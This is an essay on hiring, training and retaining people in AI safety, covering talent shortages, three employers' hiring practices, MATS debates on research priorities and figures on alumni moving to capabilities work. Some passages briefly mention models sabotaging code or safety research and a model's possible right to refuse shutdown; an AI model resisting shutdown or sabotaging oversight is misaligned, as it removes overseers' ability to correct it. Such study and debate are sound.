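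*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports that research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while programmes for other roles expected to train around 300. The field therefore produces many junior researchers but few generalists, who run programmes, manage staff and keep organizations working. Senior operations staff are especially scarce. Employers want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". An empty senior operations post can do more damage than an empty research post, because an organization without a head of operations may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise afford.

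Grantmaking has the same problem. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, only a few dozen people worldwide decide which AI safety projects get money, and employers often fill these jobs with people who have little professional experience. Information about policy jobs is thinner, but it suggests a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both the technology and government. The review relies heavily on posts by people who run training programmes, and they have an interest in reporting that the field needs more training.

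AI safety research is short of supervisors. The employers MATS Research interviewed had money for junior staff but not enough senior researchers to supervise them, so they hired only people who needed little help. AI tools may be making this worse, because juniors often accept badly designed code that experienced engineers would catch, and someone else has to rewrite it. If so, the field has less and less use for enthusiastic beginners, the people a student movement is best at supplying.

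Job openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, but recruiters report that zero to five of them meet the basic requirements. Combining two requirements can shrink a pool this much. Suppose 400 people apply, one in ten has senior experience, and one in ten knows the field well. If the two are unrelated, four people have both. In a field this young, senior people are probably less likely to know it well, so the true number would be lower. An employer who dropped the requirement for field knowledge and taught the new manager about AI safety could choose from 40.

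Whether employers can hire for professional skill and teach AI safety afterward depends on how long the teaching takes. Some employers think a competent senior professional can learn enough in weeks, and one hired a person with no background in the field who did so and made the organization much more effective. An experienced organizer of AI safety groups doubts that this is common without a great deal of individual help, because people in the field hold very different views of the problem and a newcomer can memorize a summary of each without understanding any of them. How much a new hire needs to know beforehand probably depends on the job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* separates work like finance and law, for which employers can usually hire outsiders, from program and talent management, for which they usually want someone who knows the field. Recruiters and funders need the most knowledge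 of the field, since they have to judge which people and projects are worth backing.

Some of the people who fail to get into AI safety have a lot of experience. Of 18 professionals who described their attempts to move into AI safety in 2026, seven could no longer justify the effort. One senior professional went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Several people told another applicant, who had spent more than 20 years in public health, that former government employees are too rigid for the field.

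Rejected applicants have an obvious reason to blame the process, and most of these 18 came forward after reading an article about how hard it is for outsiders to get in. Some of the rejections were surely right. One employer found that applicants with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in a work trial, while someone with a less suitable background did very well. This supports testing every applicant's work, which is also fairer to outsiders than relying on a résumé or a conversation about values.

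Outsiders do sometimes succeed. Joping Chai became people and operations manager at Apollo Research, which looks for signs of deception in AI models, after working for a consulting firm, an online retailer and Singapore's civil service. Chai spoke at *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a 2026 event whose organizers conceded that the way into such jobs is "largely informal" and relies heavily on referrals.

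### How three employers hire

Job advertisements from an independent research organization, a frontier lab and a government institute show how much each relies on shared values, but all three put most of their hiring effort into testing skill.

METR asks the most about strategy. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* calls for a researcher who understands how a project fits the organization's overall mission, and who therefore asks whether a result will still hold for future models. METR also wants a director of operations with a deep understanding of its "theory of change", its account of how its work will reduce risk. The requirement for its security chief is simpler. METR's *Chief Information Security Officer* lists many specialist skills and calls for someone "mission-aligned", which makes sense for a person who will guard other people's secrets. An older advertisement, METR's *Technical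 Recruiter*, asked the new recruiter to assess skill, cultural fit and commitment to the mission in a first interview. A newcomer to EA could meet any of these requirements.

According to its *Careers* page, METR tests skill with some combination of a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews and a work trial of about two days. It pays applicants for the tasks and the trial where visa and other rules allow. This process gives METR some of the information about strangers that other employers get from a trusted colleague's recommendation. But two days is short. Some employers that MATS Research interviewed thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether a researcher could work independently, while others wanted four-week trials so they could assess more people. A four-week trial would exclude most people who already have a job.

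Anthropic asks for less in writing. For its alignment team, which studies how to keep powerful models under control, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists engineering or research experience, "some familiarity with technical AI safety research" and people who "care about the impacts of AI". Hardly anyone would say they don't meet the last requirement. The company is also willing to teach machine learning, since about half of its technical staff had no previous experience of it, according to Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*.

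Anthropic examines every candidate's motives in a culture interview with an employee whom colleagues have nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The question fits the company's stated values, since *Join the team* describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions." It also addresses a concern of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who Axios reports has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

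The question is better than "Do you care about safety?" because it specifies what the candidate would lose. But the candidate loses nothing during the interview, and anyone who reads Axios can now prepare an answer. The question also conflates commitment to the mission with agreement about strategy. A candidate might be happy to lose the money and still think that giving up would be a mistake, because less careful companies would take Anthropic's place. To learn about motive, an interviewer should ask whether the candidate is worried about losing the money or about those companies taking over.

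The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, comes closest to hiring for professional skill. Its advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, lists what it wants from scientists: experience with language models, good research judgement and the ability to "poke holes in safety claims". Training at a programme like MATS is an advantage but not a requirement. None of the requirements concerns moral philosophy or the probability of extinction. Applicants may face up to six stages, including a technical assessment, a research interview and a behavioural interview.

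The institute has other ways to guard against bad motives. New staff need a criminal-record check and basic security clearance, and must follow the Civil Service Code, which sets standards of conduct. Civil services have long experience of getting good work from people who disagree with the government of the day. A nonprofit with 20 staff can't vet people as a state can, but it can write a conflict-of-interest policy and have a second person check important results.

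The pay applicants accept also gives employers some evidence about their motives. UK AISI expected to pay most successful applicants for this job between £85,000 and £95,000, while Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 for its research post in San Francisco. Someone who could get either job and chooses the institute probably isn't motivated mainly by money, though they may just prefer London. METR offers base salaries that compete with the top AI labs, so it gives up most of this evidence but can recruit people who couldn't afford a large pay cut. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts this pressure to raise pay, because even motivated workers need better terms as profit-making employers raise theirs.

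| Employer | Main tests of skill | What it asks about mission | What it asks about strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Coding test, paid tasks, work trial of about two days | Commitment, even from its security chief | Researchers and the head of operations should understand how the work reduces risk |
| Anthropic, alignment team | Interviews in the programming language Python | Concern about AI's impacts, then a culture interview | Some familiarity with safety research |
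| UK AISI, research team | Technical assessment and research interview | Care about "work that matters", plus vetting and a code of conduct | Ability to judge what is important and criticize safety claims |

### Matching the requirement to the job

An employer can decide how much a job requires shared values by considering how soon it would notice bad work and how many of the organization's decisions the person will make. A payroll manager's mistakes are noticed at the end of the month, and the job involves few decisions about research. If a research lead makes a mistake, ten people may spend two years on the wrong problem before anyone notices.

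Employers rarely have good reason to require that staff belong to EA. Even someone who works with EA groups only needs to know the movement and get along with its members, and a friendly outsider can do both. An employer that needs agreement on strategy should require it only on broad points. A research lead who accepts that loss of control is a serious danger, and that experiments can reduce it, can still dispute most current projects and should feel free to do so.

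Research management jobs are the hardest to classify. Some employers would rather teach a researcher to manage than teach a manager enough machine learning to set priorities. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a great research manager needn't have been a great researcher. An organization can avoid the choice by splitting the job between a professional manager, who handles people and deadlines, and a senior researcher, who decides what to study.

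The table is a starting point for a small AI safety organization. Anyone who moves to a job lower in the table should go through the check for that job, even if they joined with perfect EA credentials.

| Role | Caring about the mission | View of strategy | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant or payroll manager | Ordinary commitment to the job | None needed | References and a practical test |
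| Security chief | Strong, because of access to secrets | Should understand who might attack and why | Background check and a simulated break-in |
| Engineer on projects that others choose | Helpful, and more so when results are hard to verify | Should understand the purpose of the project | Paid coding task |
| Liaison with EA groups | Genuine interest | Should know EA and explain the organization's work fairly | Practice conversation with a sceptical student |
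| Policy adviser | Genuine interest | Should understand the strategy and its political limits | Short memo for an unconvinced official |
| Programme manager or recruiter | Genuine interest | Should understand which people and skills the field lacks | Choice between several imperfect applicants |
| Head of operations | Strong | Should understand it well enough to set a budget | References from former staff and a budgeting exercise |
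| Grantmaker | Strong | Should understand several rival strategies | Written review of a real proposal, with the best objection to the applicant's own verdict |
| Research lead | Strong | Should agree on the main danger and be free to dispute the rest | Research proposal, defended against a critic |

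## Teaching recruits to choose the most important problems

An employer can tell a new engineer what to work on, but researchers who stay in the field eventually choose their own problems. People who worry about recruiting without EA expect newcomers to choose badly. A recruit may do competent research on a question whose answer would hardly reduce the risk from AI, or may start on a good question and refuse to leave it when another becomes more urgent.

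If work on the best problem reduces risk ten times as much as work on a minor one, choosing well matters more than most differences in skill. Nobody knows whether real problems differ by that much. Suppose they do, and an average researcher achieves 10 units of risk reduction a year on the best problem and 1 unit on a minor one. Someone twice as skilled who picks the minor problem achieves only 2. Now suppose the best problem loses its importance after two years, perhaps because companies have solved it, and further work on it achieves only 1 unit a year. Over five years, an average researcher who stays on it achieves 2 × 10 + 3 × 1, or 23 units. One who takes six months to learn a new subject and then works on the new best problem achieves 2 × 10 + 2.5 × 10, or 45 units.

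Recruiters can't just tell recruits which problems are most important, because experts disagree. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews published by the research organization FAR.AI, the most common disaster scenario was a takeover by AI that doesn't share human goals. Some interviewees disputed the assumptions behind that scenario, and others worried more about extreme inequality, failing institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Two well-informed people could therefore rate the same project very differently.

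### The argument over MATS participants

The sharpest public argument about this began in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025). In the post, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argued that the field gives too little status to people who start organizations and train researchers. He then said in the comments that the standard at MATS had risen with every programme.

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, thought the typical participant had obviously been getting worse. By the end of a programme, he said, half of them "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". He conceded that they might be better at machine learning than the early participants, but thought they contributed less to the field.

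Kidd replied that, in his experience, the claim about half the participants was wrong. He agreed that the average participant now probably spends far more time on experiments, and less on reading about strategy, than three years earlier. He thought this was good. More and more mentors mainly want people who can carry out research. Kidd said that even the technical mentors Habryka admired seemed to think people could learn strategy on the job.

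Another MATS mentor disagreed with both of them about what to look for in technical researchers. This mentor was "not very sold" on concern about existential risk as a test, and preferred people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works. Caring about the risk is sometimes a good sign of that wish, but a person can have one without the other. MATS participants didn't do well by this standard either, since the mentor thought a large majority of the projects at the latest display of their work were shallow.

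At least one MATS research stream selects for curiosity. MATS's *Richard Ngo* page lists no required qualifications and asks for "very clear and curious thinking", which applicants might demonstrate with a great blog post or a creative project. Selecting for curiosity has a drawback, though, because a better understanding of intelligence can also help people build more intelligent systems.

### The facts and the needs of the field

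Habryka and Kidd both relied on personal impressions to judge whether half the participants could explain the danger. Someone who had attended the fourth and eighth programmes gave more detail. This participant had met people in the eighth who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but believed that most were very concerned about it. In an informal poll, a significant minority said they had preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book about the danger. The preorders show serious interest among some participants, but they don't measure how many could explain the danger, since people can understand the argument without buying the book.

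The same participant proposed a test, taken without internet access, with questions such as why training by trial and error might give a system a drive to seek power. MATS could settle the factual dispute in an afternoon by giving this test to a whole cohort and having outsiders mark it without seeing names. The nearest existing figures come from halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, when mentors gave participants an average of 7.0 out of 10 for their theories of change. The rating was meant to cover participants' understanding of the risks and their ability to make plans based on it. But that was three programmes before the eighth, and a mentor who mostly discusses experiments may not know how well a participant understands anything else.

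Even perfect scores on the test wouldn't show what the field needs. A participant who explains well why AI might cause extinction could still choose a trivial project, and one who has never thought about extinction could build a tool that a more strategic colleague needs. If mentors choose the projects and choose them well, Kidd can reasonably select participants for skill.

Habryka doubted that mentors could be trusted with this. He said most of the MATS mentors whose research he considered good didn't necessarily know what mattered most for the field. He also thought big employers push training programmes to supply people who carry out other people's plans, when the field needs more people who can make plans. He disagreed with the curious mentor less than it first seemed, explaining that he had been thinking of people he would want to hire, felt much less strongly about the field as a whole,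 and could get excited about a programme devoted to understanding intelligence.

Kidd also expects that mentors may value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over running and refining experiments. If so, recruits whom programmes pick today for their coding skill will need to judge which experiments are worth running, perhaps within a year or two. That is a reason to teach prioritization even to people who don't need it for their first project.

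### Who really chooses the problem

A fellowship programme decides much of what its participants work on. In winter 2023–24, the most common arrangement at MATS was for a mentor to shape the participant's project, and some mentors assigned topics or offered a list. Interpretability accounted for 44% of participants' research. MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability, one branch of it, was overrepresented, and planned to reduce interpretability to 35% the following summer and raise research on supervising and controlling AI from 17% to 27%. It pursued these changes mainly by choosing different mentors, so it did not need to persuade participants to change topics.

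This is a quick way to move recruits away from a fashionable subject. Applicants' own preferences would not have done it, since interpretability was still the most popular subject among them. But it only works if the people choosing the mentors are right about which problems matter. A commenter named Jeremy thought they were wrong, and wrote that MATS had got rid of nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Jeremy added that it is very hard to get other people to work on the right problem without their "slipping off" onto an easier and useless one. Kidd answered that the complaint concerned two mentors, and that a committee of experts had informed the decision.

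Jeremy then apologized for singling out MATS and called it the most impressively well-run organization he had encountered. But he didn't accept the committee as an excuse. He said the people who run a programme should be able to defend its research priorities themselves, and he credited Kidd and his colleagues with doing so. A recruiter can apply the same standard to a student group. An organizer who recommends interpretability should be able to explain why it is more important than the alternatives without appealing to a famous researcher's opinion.

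Participants may also know which problem matters most and have good reasons to avoid it. The curious mentor pointed out that mentors may want participants to spend their time thinking, but participants' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily recognize as achievements. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, participants named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety more often than anything else. Someone in that position will sensibly prefer a modest experiment that yields a paper in ten weeks to an important question that might yield nothing. A mentor might change this by promising a good reference for careful work on a hard question, but more lectures on strategy won't.

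Rapid growth makes judgement harder to pass on. A later comment on *AI safety undervalues founders* compares the field's growth to "Eternal September", early internet users' name for the period when newcomers began joining their discussion boards faster than anyone could teach them the customs. Kidd estimates that the number of working researchers is growing by 25% a year, and discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. The table shows how many experienced colleagues each newcomer would have if nobody left.

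| Growth of the field | Yearly rate | People in their first year | Experienced colleagues per newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd's estimate of the current rate | 25% | 20% | 4 |
| Tenfold in eight years | 33% | 25% | 3 |
| A hundredfold in eight years | 78% | 44% | 1.3 |

In the bottom row, nearly half of the "experienced" colleagues would be in their second year. Kidd says he doesn't really understand the worry about diluting the field, because funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high. That addresses the worry about skill, which applicants can bring from elsewhere, but is less convincing for knowledge of the field's priorities, which newcomers mostly learn from people already in it.

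### Whether EA recruits choose better

MacAskill reports an argument others have made to him that "EA-types" tend to be far more valuable than other people, even within AI safety. They argue that the best work usually comes from someone who understands the whole problem, notices something important that almost nobody is doing, and does it. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* gives the control of untrustworthy models and the security of AI companies' secrets as examples. It also quotes Caleb Parikh's list of influential people in the field whom he considers at least close to EA, including Neel Nanda, Ajeya Cotra and Beth Barnes.

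The list is weak evidence that EA teaches people to choose well. For years the field recruited largely through EA, so most of its senior people would have links to the movement even if EA recruits were no better than anyone else. Parikh acknowledged some selection bias from knowing a lot of effective altruists, and that some of the people listed wouldn't call themselves effective altruists. MacAskill says that many of the better examples are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't check them.

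There is also some evidence that EA groups don't teach prioritization as well as they claim. In *University EA groups need fixing*, the former president of Columbia's EA club describes asking the five participants in an introductory course, in its final week, which problem was most pressing. Two chose global health, one chose climate change, and two, who had no background in AI, chose AI safety. The organizer encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced programmes, and didn't follow up with the other three.

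The organizer had become convinced in much the same way. A few months after joining, they went to a retreat where almost everybody said AI safety was the most important cause. They didn't know enough to argue and had no time to read opposing arguments, so they went home believing it. People at EA events then rewarded them socially for saying so. When they later had doubts, others expected them to justify those doubts, though nobody had asked them to justify agreeing.

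The organizer did know some committed members who had not settled on AI. Most had either cared about animal welfare before joining and stayed with it, or studied biology and gone into pandemic prevention. This pattern suggests that many members never seriously compared the causes, though a biologist has a good reason to work on pandemics. Agreement doesn't prove that people haven't thought either, since a class that works through the same sum should get the same answer. It is more worrying that, in the organizer's view, few members would admit to having simply deferred to an organization such as 80,000 Hours.

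A commenter on the post explained that organizers let this happen because they want their group to succeed, and new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Organizers of a standalone AI safety group face the same temptation, because they can count places on fellowships.

This account comes from one disillusioned organizer, who admits to an aggressive tone and probably overestimates how much course leaders influence students. It is also about choosing between causes, while a safety researcher mostly chooses between problems within AI. Practice at comparing causes may help with comparing research problems, but a student who deferred to 80,000 Hours about AI may later defer to a well-known researcher about interpretability. EA probably attracts more than its share of people who enjoy comparing problems, but it is much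 less clear that joining an EA group makes anyone better at it.

Committed people can be slow to switch, too. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he said so, people asked whether he was more than 99% certain, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the remaining 1%. But a problem that has become 100 times less important may no longer be the most important one. A problem that used to look a fiftieth as important would now look twice as important. Dedication can make this harder to notice, because someone who has built a career and a circle of friends around one danger loses a lot by deciding that it has passed. A newcomer without those ties might find it easier to leave.

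### When values change the answer

EA and non-EA recruits may also differ in what they want, not only in how well they pursue the same goal. Zabel conceded in her memo on recruiting that this could happen with digital minds, meaning AI systems or other programs that have experiences of their own. Effective altruists might come to see the welfare of digital minds as more important than reducing the risk of misaligned AI, and the two aims might conflict.

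Researchers who want to keep control of a model may deceive it during tests, train away its objections to being shut down, and delete copies that misbehave. If the model can suffer or has interests of its own, some of this could be seriously wrong. But giving the model a right to refuse could make a dangerous system harder to stop. A recruit who joined to protect family and friends might regard the model's welfare as a distraction, while one who joined to help all beings that can suffer might accept a little more danger to humans to avoid mistreating millions of digital minds.

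Zabel concluded that people who care only about existential risk are somewhat less helpful, from an EA point of view, than equally able people who share EA's values. She didn't think this outweighed the case for recruiting them. That seems right for most jobs, since someone who secures a company's computers will rarely have to weigh a model's interests against human safety. The difference in values matters more for the few people who will write a company's policy on how to treat its models.

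MacAskill goes much further. He wants EA to adopt the mission of making the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, including problems AI safety usually leaves out, such as the welfare and character of AI systems, the use of AI to seize power, AI's effects on public reasoning, and the governance of space. He thinks persuading people to work on these problems would generally do more good than adding technical safety researchers, partly because so few people are being trained for them. MATS and similar fellowships already supply safety researchers, and some employers pay new ones around $1 million a year, including shares. MacAskill sees almost no equivalent for many of the other problems.

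He also argues that these problems particularly suit people with an EA mindset, which includes seeking the truth, caring about scale, and changing one's mind quickly. His argument is more convincing for some of these problems than for others.

| Problem | Why a non-EA recruit might already care | Where values could change the priority |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | It could kill them and everyone they know | Rarely, while the danger seems close |
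| Using AI to seize power | They value democracy or have lived without it | How much it matters that a regime might last for centuries |
| Welfare of AI systems | They dislike cruelty and think AI might suffer | Whether to accept any extra risk to humans |
| Governance of space | They work in law or defence | Whether to spend time now on a question that mostly affects future people |

Constitutional lawyers and former army officers are good people to recruit for research on AI-assisted coups, and most of them have never heard of EA. For research on the welfare of AI systems, a subject that still sounds strange to many people, EA groups are a sensible place to look because they have long discussed the interests of unfamiliar creatures such as insects. Philosophy departments and animal-welfare charities are also sensible places to look.

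MacAskill acknowledges that his main arguments will seem weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, because reducing that risk would then matter more than almost anything else. He also warns that the new areas have few organizations or fellowships to absorb people, so a recruiter who steers a student into space governance may leave them with nobody to work for. He expects most interested people to pursue other careers for now and switch when the field is ready, which requires the flexibility that critics fear non-EA recruits lack.

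MacAskill suggests spending 30% or more of the time in EA courses on problems outside AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health. He thinks AI safety groups should broaden their scope too, but gives no figure. An eight-week course could spend one session on a power grab by humans and another on the welfare of AI systems. Students who care about either would then learn that such work exists, and the rest would have to explain why they still put loss of control first.

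### What programmes teach and what it achieves

MATS has tried several ways to teach prioritization, and its winter 2023–24 programme produced the most detailed figures.

| Method | Attendance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weekly discussions of AI strategy | Participants attended unless they opted out; the median person went to four | 51% wanted fewer discussions and another 5.7% wanted many fewer |
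| Twelve seminars by guest researchers | Optional | Average rating of 6.8 out of 10, where 10 meant a significant change in research interests or priorities |
| Written research plan | Compulsory | Median mark of 76 out of 100 from former participants |

Participants also rated themselves at the start and end of the programme. Their ratings for theory of change rose by an average of 1.25 points out of 10, less than for technical skill (1.53) or knowledge of other organizations' research (1.93). These gains are small and self-reported, and MATS had no comparison group. Participants spent ten weeks in Berkeley among safety researchers, and informal conversations there might have produced the same gains.

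After that programme MATS planned to make the discussions opt-in, to save time for people unlikely to benefit. But the people who most need to think about strategy may be the least likely to sign up. Kidd said in 2025 that strategy workshops and reading groups had generally drawn little interest compared with the seminars, some of which feature well-known strategists. One commenter blamed competition for places in the funded extension that follows the main programme. Kidd doubted that the pressure was still great, since MATS had given 75% of the last cohort a six-month extension. People may also prefer seminars because they can just listen, whereas in a discussion group they might reveal how little they have thought about the subject.

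The research plan looks more promising because it concerns the participant's own project. Each participant had to name a danger from AI, explain how their research might reduce it, and set out the steps. But the plan was due halfway through the programme, when participants had spent about five weeks on their projects and had little to gain from discovering that the work didn't matter. Many also reused parts of their plans in grant applications, which gave them another reason to make the work sound important. So a good mark shows that a participant can defend a project, but it doesn't show whether they would have dropped a bad one.

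Programmes could ask fellows for a one-page version before they choose a project. Suppose a fellow wants to build a monitor that catches AI models sabotaging computer code. The fellow would write down which disaster the monitor might prevent, which companies would use it, and what they would work on otherwise. They would also write down what would make them stop, such as learning that the main companies already have a better monitor. The mentor could return to that last answer every month. This would prepare people to change priorities, which a single lecture on strategy is unlikely to do.

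Neel Nanda did something similar in the training period before the same winter programme. Trainees hoping to study the inner workings of models discussed whether that research is useful at all. The timing was good because they had not yet started their main projects.

Student groups can do this with few resources. The former Columbia president suggests writing fellowships, in which members work out their own ranking of causes. Members of an AI safety group could instead compare three problems within AI and write the best case against their favourite. The former president would also like experienced people to ask newcomers why they take AI safety seriously before telling them where to apply, even if thinking about the question leads some of them to work on something else. Organizers who count only fellowship places will see this as a failure to recruit.

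## Keeping recruits in safety work

A recruit who has learned to choose important problems can still leave for a job that makes AI systems more powerful. Estimates of the share of fellowship alumni who do this range from about 1% to about 10%. Most of them probably do little to speed up AI progress, but one who founds a company or discovers a better training method could speed it up a great deal.

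### How people drift

Safety and capabilities researchers need many of the same skills. Someone who spends three months training language models to reveal hidden goals also learns how to train language models. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, the most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people) and a stronger résumé (30). Both are just as useful for getting a capabilities job. When MATS began to advertise more widely in 2023, it worried that people who didn't care much about existential risk would apply to get mentors from frontier labs, would become better capabilities researchers sooner, and would take places from people who did care.

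Some people drift away from safety work because they can't find a job in it. In 2023, readers of Jeyapragasan's comparison of EA and AI safety groups described graduates who were applying for safety and capabilities jobs at the same time. They had also heard MATS participants joke about having to work on capabilities if they couldn't find a safety job. One alum told MATS in its 2024 survey that they had applied for years to every safety job that fitted their constraints, and had found living on short-term grants too stressful. Someone in that position can take a capabilities job and still be just as worried about AI.

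Pay and prestige attract people too. A frontier lab may pay more than twice as much as a government institute for similar research, and its models are widely known. 80,000 Hours has recommended lab jobs partly for the labs' reputations and the connections people make there. But frontier labs also pay their safety staff well, so pay better explains why people join a lab than why they later change teams.

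Changing teams inside a lab is easy, so a researcher can leave safety work without ever deciding to. They keep the same employer, shares and friends, and may not need an interview. Suppose a safety researcher who trains a model to admit uncertainty agrees to help the product team for six weeks before a launch. The work goes well, the product team asks for another six weeks, and a year later the researcher's manager is judging them by how many coding problems the model solves.

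Other people leave deliberately, because they no longer think the danger is great or now think AI's benefits outweigh it. A better-paid safety job won't bring them back, so a programme that wants to reduce drift needs to know why people are leaving.

### Why safety research is hard to classify

Ryan Kidd of MATS doubts that anyone can cleanly separate safety work from capabilities work. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". Safety work can increase demand for more capable AI, just as passengers are more willing to board a plane that lands where they want, and then want it to go faster.

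Kidd's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people intend. It turned models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT a success and brought a lot of money into AI. Kidd was undecided about whether the method had sped up capabilities unnecessarily, and thought somebody else would soon have developed it anyway. Kidd also said that safety researchers have benefited from stronger models. For example, they could not run interesting experiments in which models debate each other until the models were good enough at debating.

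One critic of MATS would count much more of the field as capabilities work. The critic argues that methods for controlling today's models may fail on much more intelligent ones, while encouraging companies to build and release those models sooner. If the critic is right, a researcher could spend a whole career on an alignment team and still make the world less safe. The published figures would also greatly understate the problem, because nearly all of them count alignment jobs as safety work.

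One test of whether a job adds to safety is whether a company would pay for the work if nobody there worried about catastrophe. A company that sells a chatbot will pay someone to stop it inventing legal cases, so a recruit who takes that job probably adds little to safety, even if they mean well and their team has "alignment" in its name. The company has less commercial reason to pay for a test of whether its model would sabotage the company's safety research. Many jobs fall between these two, and a programme that tracks its alumni would do better to count those jobs separately than to force them into either group.

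### What the counts show

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and published the results in 2024. Of the 72 people in the analysis, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

MATS first published this last figure as 7%, or five people. It then noticed that two of the five hadn't completed the programme in time to belong in the survey. Two others had first answered in September 2024, too late for the dataset used in the report. Adding these two late respondents would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that figure misleading, because several other alumni also answered late and it would be unfair to add only the ones working on capabilities. That is reasonable, but 1.4% is still an uncertain estimate.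 Even if the 72 had been a random sample of alumni, one case among them would be compatible with a true rate as high as 7.5%.

Only 46% of the programme's alumni, about 72 of 157, responded to the survey, and 1.4% of those respondents worked on capabilities. The true rate was probably higher, because people who have left safety work have less reason to fill in a survey from a safety programme. If a tenth of the roughly 85 alumni who didn't respond worked on capabilities, the rate among all alumni was about 6%, or about 11% if a fifth did.

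The three alumni's jobs also show how unreliable the categories are. According to MATS, one described their job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" (pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model). Another worked on both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic. The third ticked the box for capabilities despite working at a start-up incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety. Some members of safety teams at frontier labs ticked both boxes.

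About a fifth of respondents reported neither kind of work. They are a larger but less alarming loss to the field than the people who moved to capabilities, and some may come back. One, a postdoctoral researcher working on other topics, still thought about alignment in their spare time.

In 2025, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS. Clay estimated that around 80% were working in AI safety and that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. These estimates don't depend on survey responses, but Clay made them quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement without a formal definition of safety work. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field may no longer mention their fellowship. Some of the 647 were still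 on a fellowship, which makes retention look better.

Clay's 4.5% is also only a rough measure of the share who work on capabilities. It may include lawyers and recruiters at frontier labs and miss people who build more powerful AI at start-ups or universities.

The survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 can't show how many people drifted away from safety work. Of the 106 respondents it analysed, about 81% were recorded under "frontier lab" (50% to 100% depending on the cohort), and about 95% were recorded as working at an AI safety organization. At least three quarters must therefore have been in both categories, and the analysis doesn't separate a lab's safety team from its other teams. MATS also warns that successful alumni who had stayed in touch were more likely to respond.

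The newest, less reassuring figure comes from a 2026 discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, where someone writing for MATS said that its career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. MATS also says that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. If the two figures cover roughly the same people, about 10% of alumni work on capabilities, seven times the share in the 2024 survey.

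| Source of figures | People covered | In safety work | In or near capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni survey, 2024 | 72 | 78% | 1.4%, or 4.1% with two late answers |
| Clay's LinkedIn profiles, 2025 | 647 | about 80% | 4.5% at frontier labs outside safety teams |
| Alumni survey, 2025 | 106 | about 95% at safety organizations | Not separated |
| Career data, 2026 | MATS alumni | about 80% | about 10%, if the two figures can be combined |

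Recruiters who still quote 1.4% are using the most favorable figure available, but the rise to 10% may not mean that people have become more likely to leave. The career data probably include people who didn't answer the survey, and early alumni have had more time to change jobs. Frontier labs have also hired many more people since 2024.

People's jobs soon after a programme poorly predict their later careers. MATS followed 36 participants in its spring 2024 extension, a period of further research for selected fellows. Within five months of the programme, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. One in three was doing independent research, and many of them would later need a job or another grant.

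### When drift would outweigh the gains

Suppose that 95 of every 100 recruits do safety work and five do capabilities work, and that each capabilities worker cancels the good done by c safety workers. The net gain is then 95 − 5c safety workers. This is a gain of 94.5 if c is 0.1 and a loss of 5 if c is 20. Recruitment breaks even when c is 19.

The second column of results below uses the newer ratio of eight to one, or about 89 safety workers to 11 capabilities workers. At that ratio, the break-even value of c is about 8.

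| Safety workers cancelled by one capabilities worker | Net result, 95 and 5 | Net result, 89 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +94.5 | +87.9 |
| 1 | +90 | +78 |
| 10 | +45 | −21 |
| 20 | −5 | −131 |

Nobody has measured c, but several people have guessed it. In a 2023 post, Jeyapragasan wrote that recruitment might do good overall even if it produced more than ten typical capabilities researchers for every typical safety researcher, which puts c below 0.1. A commenter on the post suggested using the existing ratio between the two fields, which they put at about 20 to 1, making c about 0.05. MATS thought that year that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, which puts c between 0.1 and 0.2. In the 2026 discussion, the person writing for MATS had moved to about 0.01, though they thought 0.1 was still plausible.

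People in the 2023 discussion also guessed how many recruits would move into capabilities research. One estimated one capabilities researcher for every 10 to 50 safety researchers, with 20 as the best single guess. Another expected more recruits to move. The eight-to-one ratio at MATS suggests that the second person was closer, at least for research fellowships.

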